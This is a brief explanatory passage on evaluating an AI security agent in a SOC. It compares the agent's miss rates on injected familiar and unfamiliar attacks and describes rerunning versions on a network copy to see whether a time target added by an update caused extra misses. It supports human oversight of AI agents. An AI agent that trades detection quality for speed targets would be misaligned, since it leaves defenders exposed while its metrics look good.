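The agent missed 4 of the 20 unfamiliar attacks but only 1 of the 30 familiar ones. Chance could explain that gap, so the SOC should inject additional unfamiliar attacks before it lets the agent close more kinds of alert.

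Suppose the supplier then releases an update that halves the time the agent takes to close alerts, and next month the agent misses 9 of 20 unfamiliar attacks. The new attacks may have been harder. To find out, the SOC can run the same injected attacks through the old and new versions on a copy of its network. If the update also added a time target to the agent's instructions, running the new version again without that target would show whether the target caused the additional misses.
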